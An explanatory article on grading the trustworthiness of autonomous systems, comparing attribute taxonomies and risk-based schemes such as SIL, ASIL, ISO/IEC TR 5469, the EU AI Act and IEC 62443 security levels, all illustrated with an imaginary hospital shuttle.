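# Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems: Grades and Trade-offs among Safety, Security, Privacy, Lawfulness and Comprehensibility

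## What trustworthiness means for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides and acts towards a goal with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless shuttles, delivery robots, robot vacuum cleaners and software that assigns work to the staff of a large organisation without a dispatcher. The system's trustworthiness is the degree to which somebody can show that it meets justified expectations. The word came into engineering from computing. *A Short Introduction into Trustworthiness* (Buchheit, Hirsch and Schrecker, 2018) traces its history from the list of "dimensions" for networked computers that the Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness drew up in 1999 to the five characteristics that the Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry body, settled on in 2016: safety, security, reliability, resilience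 and privacy. Trustworthiness matters more when a system is autonomous, because no human operator is there to make up for what the designers missed.

An imaginary driverless shuttle runs at up to 20 km/h between a railway station and a hospital. Cameras watch the road and the cabin, a radio link lets a remote operator help when the shuttle gets stuck, and an event recorder keeps images and data from the minutes before any incident. Its designers will face many conflicts between goals. The radio link also gives attackers a way in. The recorder helps investigators reconstruct a collision, but it also stores the faces of people on their way to hospital. A driving program simple enough to explain to a passenger may drive less well than an opaque one, and a shuttle that never crosses a solid line may be stuck for hours behind a badly parked van.

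### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a classic source from research on organisations, defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Passengers on the shuttle are in this position because they have no brake pedal. On this account, predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, but they will be reluctant to tell him.

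Their definition applies only to trust in a party whom the trusting person perceives to act with volition. Engineers tend to drop this condition, and it is doubtful that a shuttle meets it. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, applies the definition to autonomous machines without the condition. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, object that a machine cannot intend good or be honest as a person can, and they look for benevolence in the intentions behind the design. They also note that a user's trust in a system depends partly on trust in the institutions behind it. This suggests that we can keep the original definition if we say that the passenger trusts the operating company and the inspectors, who have volition, and merely relies on the shuttle.

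People may trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Passengers may like a shuttle with a smooth ride and a friendly voice even though its sensors work badly at dusk, and avoid a thoroughly tested one because it brakes jerkily. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) therefore holds that a system must be safe and that people must also be able to see that it is safe. A survey showing that passengers are content is good evidence that they trust the shuttle, but poor evidence that it is trustworthy.

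Not every definition follows this approach. The Industrial Internet Consortium's definition, which Buchheit and colleagues quote, makes trustworthiness the degree of confidence one has that the system performs as expected, but confidence is a state of the observer. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC TS 5723 comes closer by defining trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, though it doesn't require those expectations to be justified. This omission matters because a late passenger may expect the shuttle to run a red light, and the shuttle should not be rated less trustworthy for refusing.

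### The attributes and the competing lists

Six attributes cover most of what people expect of such a machine. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk to people's life and health and, less directly, to property and the environment. For example, the shuttle stops for a child who runs into the road. Security is protection of the system against unauthorised access, change or destruction, as when the shuttle rejects a forged command on its radio link. Buchheit and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that security protects the system from people, while safety protects people from the system. Privacy is a person's power to control or influence what others collect, store and disclose about them. The shuttle respects privacy if, for example, it blurs the faces of passers-by before any image leaves the vehicle.

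Lawfulness is the compliance of the system's design and behaviour with the law that applies to it. The shuttle complies, for example, when it gives way at a pedestrian crossing. Comprehensibility is how well a given person can find out what the system did, why, and what it will do next, so it varies from person to person. A display that reads "waiting for a cyclist" satisfies a passenger but is of little use to an accident investigator, who needs the event recorder. Comprehensibility covers several ideas that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, keeps separate: transparency concerns what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user.

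Finally, function is the service that the system exists to deliver and how well it delivers it. For the shuttle, this means arriving every ten minutes. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats function as part of trustworthiness, and not only as what the system is trusted to do, because a vehicle that stands still does no harm, so a designer who maximised safety alone would never let it leave the depot. The paper's example is a market square full of pedestrians, where a British driver edges forward at low speed until people make room, but an automated vehicle that keeps well clear of everybody cannot get through.

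Other authors divide trustworthiness differently. Máté and colleagues reviewed 128 works on the subject and found no agreed taxonomy, with the number of characteristics ranging from five to more than forty. Three lists show how much the taxonomies differ.

Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, treat trustworthiness as a combination of aspects that the user defines and that may be specific to the project, and they name some likely ones. This lets engineers drop aspects that don't apply, such as privacy for a machine that never encounters people. But two projects can then both be called trustworthy in different senses, and whoever chooses the aspects can leave out an awkward one.

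The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that advised the Commission, by contrast sets the same three components for everybody. Trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The AI Standards Hub's summary of the guidelines adds that each component is necessary but none is sufficient. Rueß tabulates the guidelines' seven requirements, which are more concrete than the components.

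Chance and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers and standards, collected the terms for desirable properties, grouped those with related meanings and counted them. This produced eight categories, which they order from more objective to more subjective: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability (how easily others can verify, understand and so regulate the system) and ethical. The count reflects what authors write about, which may not be what matters most in a given setting. Máté and colleagues also criticize the mixture of sources, from human-robot interaction to cyber-physical systems, for blurring the concerns specific to autonomy.

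| Attribute | Putzer and Wozniak | EU expert group | Chance and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | Part of robustness | No category of its own; "ethical" includes doing no harm |
| Security | Security | Part of robustness | Security |
| Privacy | Privacy | One of the seven requirements | No category of its own; security includes confidentiality |
| Lawfulness | Ethical and legal compliance | Lawful | No direct match; regulatability is about ease of oversight |
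| Comprehensibility | Not on the list, which is open | Transparency, one of the seven requirements | Regulatability, and partly "ethical" |
| Function | Functionality, reliability, availability, usability | Accuracy and reliability, within robustness | Functionality, reliability, robustness, usability, compatibility |

The most surprising cell is the first in the last column. A shuttle operator who used the eight categories as a checklist would find no entry for safety, although the same paper says a self-driving vehicle must emphasize it.

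Máté and colleagues also argue that the attributes differ in kind. Safety and reliability concern whether a system does what its designers intended, while privacy, fairness and other ethical concerns limit what they should intend. A shuttle could meet its specification perfectly even if that specification required it to film everyone and keep the footage forever. In their scheme, once a project adopts a privacy requirement, engineers can test for it much as they would any other requirement. The argument seems right, and lawfulness belongs with privacy and fairness. The argument also implies that tests against a specification cannot reveal a missing privacy requirement.

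The right list also depends on who is asking. In the same paper, users of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera care that it cleans, finds its dock and does not leak pictures of their home. They hardly think about safety, security or accountability, but a certification agency needs documentation of all three.

### An emergent property

Putzer and Wozniak call trustworthiness and its aspects emergent, meaning that engineers cannot implement them directly. These properties arise from how engineers build the system's ordinary functions and from the methods they use. Buchheit and colleagues add that the trustworthiness of a whole system depends on each subsystem and component, how the builders integrate them, and how they interact.

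An autonomous system can be unsafe even when every component works as specified, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. Suppose the camera software takes 0.6 seconds to recognise a pedestrian, the planning software 0.4 seconds to decide to stop, and the brakes 0.3 seconds to engage, all within the limits of their suppliers' contracts. The shuttle then travels 7.2 metres before it begins to slow down. At a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared it needs another 5.1 metres to stop, or 12.3 in all. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the shuttle hits him at low speed. No single component is at fault, but none of the specifications covered the total stopping distance.

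"Emergent" has a second sense in this literature. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the word in this sense for robot swarms, whose collective behaviour nobody programs explicitly. That behaviour arises as the robots interact with one another and their surroundings, and it can surprise the designers. The shuttle's stopping distance is emergent only in the first sense, since anyone who adds up the delays can predict it.

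If trustworthiness is not a property of any one component, inspecting components cannot establish it. Putzer and Wozniak conclude that the proof must rest on documentation of the development process, suitable methods and the designers' competence, combined in an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use). This evidence about the process is indirect. A careful team can still build a bad shuttle, so testing the finished vehicle on its actual route remains essential.

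### Operating conditions, certification and two kinds of grade

"On its actual route" is a substantial qualification. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, including roads, speeds, weather and users. For the shuttle, this might be one three-kilometre route, in daylight, with no more than light rain. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that most automated driving systems being considered for deployment depend on a carefully defined domain, because it keeps the task of specifying correct behaviour manageable. The UK Highway Code, for example, tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. A learner picks up what that means with an instructor's help, but a programmer has to specify it exactly. A shuttle whose domain excludes overtaking avoids this problem but can do less.

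Certification is the formal confirmation, usually by a body independent of the maker, that a system meets stated requirements. Rueß writes that current regimes require engineers to fully specify and verify both the system's behaviour and its operating context before it enters service, and he infers that nobody can certify machines that keep learning in an unpredictable world. The requirement is hard to meet but may be achievable for a shuttle with frozen software on a fixed route. For systems whose functions change in use, Chance and colleagues propose continued monitoring in operation, but they warn against putting a system into service with too much unresolved risk.

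A certifier has to compare the required grade, which is the level an attribute must reach given the risk of the use, with the achieved grade, which is the level the available evidence supports. The assessment process that Chance and colleagues outline separates the two. The interested parties discard irrelevant qualities, rate how critical each remaining one is, and then gather more evidence, from independent methods, where the rating is higher. Putzer and Wozniak likewise attach a one-dimensional Trustworthiness Performance Level to each trustworthiness requirement. Because the achieved grade reflects evidence, it can change while the vehicle stays the same. A second test campaign may raise it, and the discovery of an error in the test data will lower it.

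### Grades or a verdict

Grades are useful because a plain "yes" to whether the shuttle is safe leaves out where and for whom. There may be ample evidence for the station road by day and none for the same road in snow, yet the "yes" would cover both. Grades can also reflect how much harm a defect could do. Chance and colleagues compare a small vacuum cleaner with poor coordination, which can do limited harm, with a larger robotic assistant that has the same defect. A single verdict on coordination would be either too strict for the vacuum cleaner or too lenient for the assistant. Chance and colleagues find even the two risk classes of a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-1, too coarse to identify the qualities that matter for a given application.

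The amount of evidence for a system's trustworthiness also varies. In the star rating that Chance and colleagues sketch, a single assessment method earns the lowest rating, which suffices only for low-risk applications. The highest rating requires at least two diverse methods that agree, along with full compliance with the guidelines, and suffices for any level of risk. Grades also help a designer see what to repair, which a plain "fail" would not. In Chance and colleagues' invented example of a robot swarm, task performance is above its minimum and idle rate is below its minimum, so the remedy is to use fewer robots.

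There is also a strong case for a yes-or-no judgment. A licensing authority must either admit a shuttle to the road or refuse it, and a grade can obscure where that line falls and who drew it. Máté and colleagues, for example, define four levels for how much of the floor a robot vacuum cleaner covers (above 80, 90, 95 and 98 per cent). These levels make products easy to compare, but they don't establish which level is good enough. This hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but it would be crucial if the levels measured pedestrian detection. NIST places trustworthiness on a spectrum but leaves the threshold values to human judgment.

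Thresholds can mislead as well. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU's AI Act simplistically equates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, and that the EU oversells what its regulation can do. Part of the motive was commercial, as legislators hoped that more trust would bring more use of the technology (The Regulatory Review, *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, 2023). The criticism applies to official grades as well as pass marks, because an authority that declares a risk acceptable has decided what other people should put up with, and those people may reasonably withhold their trust.

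It is better to use both grades and an admission decision, and to keep them separate. Evidence supports a grade for each attribute in a stated operational design domain. The authority publishes the required grades beforehand and admits the system only if it meets every one. Setting those grades still takes hard judgment, but people can see that judgment and argue about it. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 4, an autonomous shuttle needs a 3 for both safety and security. Its makers can support a 4 for safety but only a 2 for security, because its radio link is unsecured. An authority that checks each attribute will refuse the shuttle, but one that checks only the average, which is exactly 3, will admit it.

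## How risk determines the grade a system must reach

An authority that publishes required grades must be able to justify each one, for example why a shuttle has to reach a 3 for safety when a robot vacuum cleaner may pass with a 1. For decades, safety engineers have derived such requirements from risk. They estimate how much harm people would suffer if a function failed, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether anybody could still prevent the harm. The higher the estimated risk, the stricter the requirement. The method determines only the required grade, so a shuttle with worn-out brakes must reach the same grade as one with excellent brakes.

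### Safety integrity levels

Many such schemes descend from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions in any industry. The analysis starts from a hazard, a possible source of harm such as a shuttle rolling backwards down a hill. Engineers then judge how serious the consequences would be, how often and how long people are in the danger zone, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the event is without the safety function. In a risk graph, one of several methods in the standard, each judgment selects a branch of a tree. The path ends at a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, unless the risk is so small that it needs no special measure or so large that a single safety function is not enough.

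Each level covers a range of failure rates. For a function needed no more than once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Rarely needed: probability of failure per demand | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
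| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shuttle's emergency brake belongs in the right-hand column, because it may have to work several times a day. A backup for the parking brake belongs in the middle one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main parking brake fails once in ten years and that half of all runaways would kill somebody. Without a backup, there would be one death every 20 years. If the authority tolerates one death in 100,000 years, the backup may fail in at most one call out of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. If it tolerates one death in 1,000 years, the backup may fail in one call out of 50, which requires only SIL 1. The required level therefore depends on the death rate somebody chooses to tolerate, even when the brake and the hill are the same.

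Failure rates describe parts that wear out, such as relays and valves. Software doesn't wear out, but it may contain a mistake that every copy repeats whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore also ties each level to design and testing methods, which become more demanding as the level rises. These methods are the hardest part of the standard to apply to machine learning, because they assume a written specification and code that a reviewer can read.

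### The automotive version

ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) run from A, the least strict, to D. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) suffices. Engineers combine a hazard with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light to moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people probably survive) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal).
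- Exposure is the share of operating time that the vehicle spends in the situation. E4 means more than 10 per cent, E3 between 1 and 10 per cent, E2 less than 1 per cent, and E1 only rare occasions.
- Controllability is the chance that the driver or another person involved averts the harm. C1 means that at least 99 per cent of people would manage it, C2 at least 90 per cent, and C3 fewer than that.

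None of these scales measures how likely the component is to fail, because the level is meant to limit that likelihood. The following table combines the three ratings.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
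| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The grade in the table depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

One hazard for the shuttle is that the emergency brake fails to respond when a pedestrian is in the way. The collision could kill (S3), pedestrians are close to the vehicle for much of its route (E4), and nobody on board has a brake pedal (C3). Together these ratings give ASIL D. S3 is the better choice for severity because the shuttle serves a hospital, and its pedestrians include frail people who could die in such a collision. Rating severity for most adults, who survive being hit at 20 km/h, would give S2 and lower the level to ASIL C.

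If the operator fences off most of the route, so that pedestrians come near the vehicle for only 6 per cent of its running time, exposure falls to E3 and the required level falls from ASIL D to ASIL C. The ISO 26262 limit on dangerous random hardware failures then rises tenfold, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. If each shuttle runs 3,650 hours a year, a fleet of 1,000 would have one such failure about every 27 years at the limit for D, and about every three years at the limit for C.

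Exposure is also the easiest rating to manipulate. The situation "pedestrian ahead" takes up more than a tenth of the running time, but adding "at dusk, in drizzle, on the slope by the car park" reduces that to less than a hundredth. An engineer who divides the situations finely enough can give each one a low rating, although the total risk hasn't changed. ISO 26262 warns against this, and an assessor should check the list of situations before the ratings.

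One component can also have conflicting requirements. If the shuttle brakes hard for no reason, a standing passenger may fall and break a hip. This hazard is rated S2 for the injury, E4 because there are usually passengers on board, and C2 because most of them are holding a rail, which gives ASIL B. The braking function therefore needs ASIL D against failing to stop and ASIL B against stopping without cause. Making the pedestrian detector more sensitive to meet the ASIL D requirement will make unwanted stops more frequent.

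ISO 26262 lets designers split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent channels instead of building every part to the highest level. Two channels built to level B can together meet a level D requirement. The shuttle could combine its camera software with a simple distance sensor that stops the vehicle for any large object. This works only if the two channels do not fail for the same reason, and fog may blind both.

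### Failures without a fault

An integrity level limits the risk from malfunctions, but a camera system can work exactly as built and still overlook a pedestrian in a dark coat. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such insufficient performance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division because engineers must keep two sets of terms and documents consistent with each other. For vehicles that drive themselves at least part of the time, ISO 21448 suggests setting an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and breaking it down into performance figures for the components. According to the paper, the standard is vague about how to do this.

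An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. If the authority tolerates one collision in ten million hours, and the shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian twice an hour, it can fail in at most one encounter in 20 million. The camera takes 20 images a second, and the shuttle must detect the person within half a second, so it has ten images. If misses were independent, a detector that overlooked people in 18 per cent of images would meet this limit, because ten misses in a row would happen about once in 28 million encounters. But a dark coat that hides a person in one image will probably hide them in the next nine, so misses are not independent, and the true failure rate could be thousands of times higher.

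Putzer and Wozniak cite an analysis by Rick Salay and two colleagues, which found that most of the 34 methods ISO 26262 lists for individual software units could apply to machine learning, and that seven needed adaptation. The standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 for ASIL D. However, Putzer and Wozniak also note that a neural network has no explicit requirements to check it against, because they are only implicit in its training data. A reviewer can therefore follow the recommended methods and still not know whether the data contained enough people in dark coats.

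### From safety to trustworthiness

VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule for "autonomous/cognitive" systems, extends the derivation of required grades from risk beyond safety. VDE (2023), the German electrical engineering association, announced the complete rule, with six parts and almost 600 pages, in September 2023. Parts 3 to 5, the core parts of VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), have a release date of July 2025. The rule draws on the lifecycle described in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* by Putzer, who co-chaired the working group, and Wozniak.

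In the lifecycle, as in the safety standards, developers analyse hazards, assess risks, define countermeasures and implement them, but the hazards can now concern any aspect of trustworthiness that the project has selected. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the rule as requiring this selection to stay the same throughout the project. This at least prevents developers from dropping privacy midway because it has become expensive.

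Developers work on three levels. At the solution level, they look at the whole setting, including the users and the surroundings, and divide the tasks between people and machine. Putzer and Wozniak locate the origin of hazards at this level, because a system usually becomes hazardous only when somebody puts it into an environment. For example, the images from the shuttle's event recorder are harmless in an empty depot, but outside a hospital they show who is visiting the oncology department. At the system level, engineers divide the resulting requirements among the components and keep track of where each requirement came from. They might, for example, have one computer blur faces and another drive. At the technology level, they build the components, following existing standards for hardware and ordinary software. For AI they use a "blueprint", a development process template for one kind of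 technique, such as neural networks that learn from labelled examples.

Each requirement in the blueprint has a Trustworthiness Performance Level (TPL), a single value that covers the safety, security and other concerns behind it. The finished component comes back with a value for how much confidence it deserves. Putzer and Wozniak justify the single TPL by the needs of the people building the component. An engineer training the face-blurring network has to know how well it must perform, and the reasons for that target matter less at that stage. Putzer and Wozniak also advise special care in the earlier analysis, where developers combine different kinds of quantities, such as random variation in the world and their own ignorance.

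Neither Putzer and Wozniak nor VDE's public descriptions of the parts give a scale of TPLs or a method for assigning one to a requirement. If the VDE rule contains them, they are in the text that VDE sells. An outsider therefore has no public counterpart to the ASIL table with which to work out the level for the face-blurring network and check the developer's answer. The Johner Institute, writing before Parts 3 to 5 were on sale, complained that the VDE rule did not yet define "risk" or "hazard", or state which measure suited which risk. VDE's working group acknowledges gaps in the methods for verification.

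The design is still attractive because it makes developers consider privacy alongside safety features such as brakes. However, it is an incomplete way to derive grades. A single level can show that a requirement is demanding, but without a public rule for assigning levels, two companies could give the same shuttle different levels, and nobody could say which was wrong.

### Grading by the role of the AI

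Another group of schemes also considers what part AI plays in the system. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts uses of AI into six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Camera network that triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without such automatic decisions | Network that detects a dirty lens |
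| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that writes the braking code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without that possibility | Tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Planner whose choice of path makes emergency stops more frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | Display that predicts arrival times |

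The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are sufficient only with additional methods. For class III, no adequate methods are known. Combining the two classifications is meant to give a qualitative overview of relative risk, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an edition identical to the international report. This overview does not replace the SIL. A camera network that triggers the brake at level A1 still needs the integrity that the hazard requires, and the class indicates how hard that integrity will be to prove.

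A shuttle maker can therefore make certification easier by changing what the AI is used for. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system built this way, in which an AI model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the forecast, while an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides the safety function. This puts the model at level D, where existing measures suffice whatever its technology class, but the safety function doesn't benefit from the forecast. The equivalent design for the shuttle would give a conventional distance sensor full control of the brakes, and the shuttle would then stop even for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

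TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to add them but is not yet in force. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, lists requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional functions that guard an AI system, and for AI as a development tool. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and the hydrogen paper still describes the specification as under development in October.

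The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by the division of authority between human and machine. In its concept paper of March 2024, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with one, and level 3 AI acts largely on its own, with a person supervising at most. EASA considers the criticality of the function separately, so a level 1 system that supports a vital decision can face heavier demands than a level 2 system with a trivial task. The paper's guidance covers levels 1 and 2. If EASA's scale applied to roads, the driverless shuttle would be at level 3, where guidance is most needed but least developed. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which was open for comment until February 2026 and is not binding until the agency adopts it.

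### The AI Act and its critics

The European Union's AI Act also bases its requirements on risk, but it sorts uses of AI into broad legal categories. In *Legal Provocations for HCI*, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) describe the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top, high-risk systems in the middle and low-risk systems at the base. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party assessment under EU product law, or if its purpose is on a list that includes education, law enforcement and the management of workers. Software that assigns work to hospital staff without a dispatcher is therefore high-risk, however well it works.

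The adopted Act of 2024 kept this approach. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) lists seven requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation. The Act leaves road vehicles largely to vehicle approval law, where the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account. A delivery robot is more likely to fall under machinery law. According to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues), the EU's Machinery Regulation, like the AI Act, sets requirements for quality and risk management where AI forms part of a safety component.

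The Act's categories amount to coarse required grades. They reflect only how much harm a system's use could do, so two shuttles on the same route belong in the same category even if one detects pedestrians twice as well. For the same reason, a system in the low-risk category is not necessarily trustworthy.

According to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, the EU wanted citizens to trust AI, set out to earn that trust by making AI trustworthy, and then came to treat AI as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. They hold that trust depends on much more than acceptable risk, including people's experience of the institutions that use the technology. An authority does not always judge whether the risks are acceptable. Urquhart and colleagues describe how some providers may assess their own systems while others must go to an independent body. A passer-by filmed by the shuttle takes part in neither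 procedure.

The best reply starts from the purpose of a law. Urquhart and colleagues distinguish legal trustworthiness from ethical trustworthiness and compare the legal kind to institutions on which societies rely, such as the social contract. Patients seldom judge a surgeon's technique themselves, so they rely on licensing, inspection and liability. A law that makes providers manage risk or face heavy fines could support trust in AI in a similar way. Urquhart and colleagues add that binding duties make it harder for companies to adopt a code of ethics without changing what they do. A legislator also needs a test that courts can apply. People can use evidence to argue about whether a risk is acceptable, but courts could hardly measure whether citizens feel justified trust.

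This reply is a good defence of the Act's duties but a weaker defence of the word "trustworthy", because licensing creates trust only where people think the licensing authority is competent and honest. Laux and his colleagues maintain something close to this. It would be fairer to advertise a shuttle's compliance mark as evidence that somebody has checked certain requirements.

### Where the method breaks

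The derivation of an ASIL assumes that a person might prevent the accident. If automatic emergency braking fails in a car with an attentive driver, the driver can still brake. If 99 per cent of drivers would brake in time, the rating is C1 and the level is B. The same software in the driverless shuttle needs a D. A remote operator would react too late to take the driver's place for this hazard. If the operator needs two seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, the shuttle travels 11 metres before it starts to slow and needs 5 more to stop. The operator can still help in other situations, such as when the shuttle is stuck behind a van. Pedestrians can sometimes jump aside, and ISO 26262 does allow for other people's reactions, but nobody should assume that nine out of ten visitors to a hospital will manage it.

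Because nearly every driving hazard is rated C3, severity and exposure alone decide the level, and many functions end up at ASIL C or D. Operating without a driver also changes what counts as a safe reaction to a fault. A conventional lane-keeping assistant can switch itself off and warn the driver. If the shuttle's steering computer switches itself off, the shuttle has no steering, so the system must keep working well enough after a fault to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop at the kerb. A high ASIL by itself does not provide this ability, so the designers must specify it as a separate requirement and provide a second way to steer.

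Privacy risks are even harder to grade, because the severity scale measures physical injury. Suppose somebody steals the event recorder's images of people entering the hospital. Exposure is E4, since the cameras run all day, and controllability is C3, since passers-by cannot avoid the lens. The ASIL the recorder's protection needs then depends on the severity, and is B if the harm counts as S1 and D if it counts as S3. No agreed scale settles whether exposing a cancer patient's diagnosis to her employer is comparable to a broken wrist or much worse. The scale also rates the injury to one person, while a single theft may do slight harm to ten thousand people. Two competent teams could therefore follow every step correctly and arrive at different levels.

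Legal harm does not fit either. When the shuttle crosses a solid line on an empty road to pass a parked van, it injures nobody, so the severity is zero and the method requires no protection. Entering the fine as the severity would turn the law into a price, which an operator with enough money may decide to pay. The harm, if there is one, is to public confidence that vehicles obey the rules, and it builds up over thousands of small violations that would each be rated harmless. For such requirements, it is better to decide directly what the shuttle must never do and what it may do only under stated conditions, and not to present these decisions as the result of a risk calculation.

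## Scales for security, comprehensibility, privacy and lawfulness

An authority needs a scale to set a required grade for the shuttle's security or privacy. Safety integrity levels are unsuitable because they limit how often a function may fail dangerously, and no such rate can be given for a hacker's attacks. Specialists in each field have built their own scales.

### Security: the attacker and the evaluation

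IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker it has to withstand.

| Security level | What the system withstands | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | A technician sends a command to the wrong vehicle |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A bored student tries passwords he found online |
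| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation | Criminals who know the control software want a ransom |
| 4 | The same, but with extensive resources and high motivation | A foreign intelligence service wants to stop the fleet |

Each level has stricter technical requirements than the one below. For logins, a level 1 system must identify and authenticate its human users, and a level 2 system must do so for each person individually. Level 3 also requires a second proof of identity from anyone connecting over an untrusted network, and level 4 requires it on any network. If the shuttle's remote operators share one password, the shuttle reaches level 1 for logins. Separate accounts would raise it to level 2. Level 3 would also require something like a hardware token, because the radio link runs over a public mobile network.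 The standard is written for factories and power plants, so applying it to a shuttle is an analogy.

The seven groups of requirements cover logins, user permissions, system integrity, confidentiality, restrictions on data flow, incident response and availability. Designers can set a different level for each group, for example 3 for the integrity of driving commands and 2 for the confidentiality of maintenance data.

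IEC 62443 also distinguishes the target level, the capability level of a component, and the level the installed system achieves. The target and achieved levels correspond to the required and achieved grades. The capability level is a useful addition because a radio module capable of level 3 achieves far less if the installer leaves the factory password in place. The achieved level can also fall when somebody publishes a tool that lets students carry out an attack that used to take an expert.

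The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, has a different kind of scale. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL) describe how rigorously evaluators have examined a product:

- EAL1: functionally tested
- EAL2: structurally tested
- EAL3: methodically tested and checked
- EAL4: methodically designed, tested and reviewed
- EAL5: semiformally designed and tested
- EAL6: semiformally verified design and tested
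- EAL7: formally verified design and tested

"Semiformal" refers to a design notation with fixed rules, and "formal" to one with a mathematical basis. A high level does not by itself mean strong protection, because the evaluators check the product against a security target, a document usually written by the maker that lists the threats, the security functions and the assumptions about the surroundings. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 after a thorough evaluation, but the requirements behind it assumed a well-managed and non-hostile community of users and covered only inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. This is roughly the threat that IEC 62443 level 1 covers.

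The shuttle's maker could do the same by buying a radio module with an EAL5 certificate whose security target assumes that nobody opens the housing, even though the shuttle is left overnight in an open car park, where someone could open it. Evaluators at higher EALs must imitate stronger attackers when they search for weaknesses, but they search only within the limits set in the security target.

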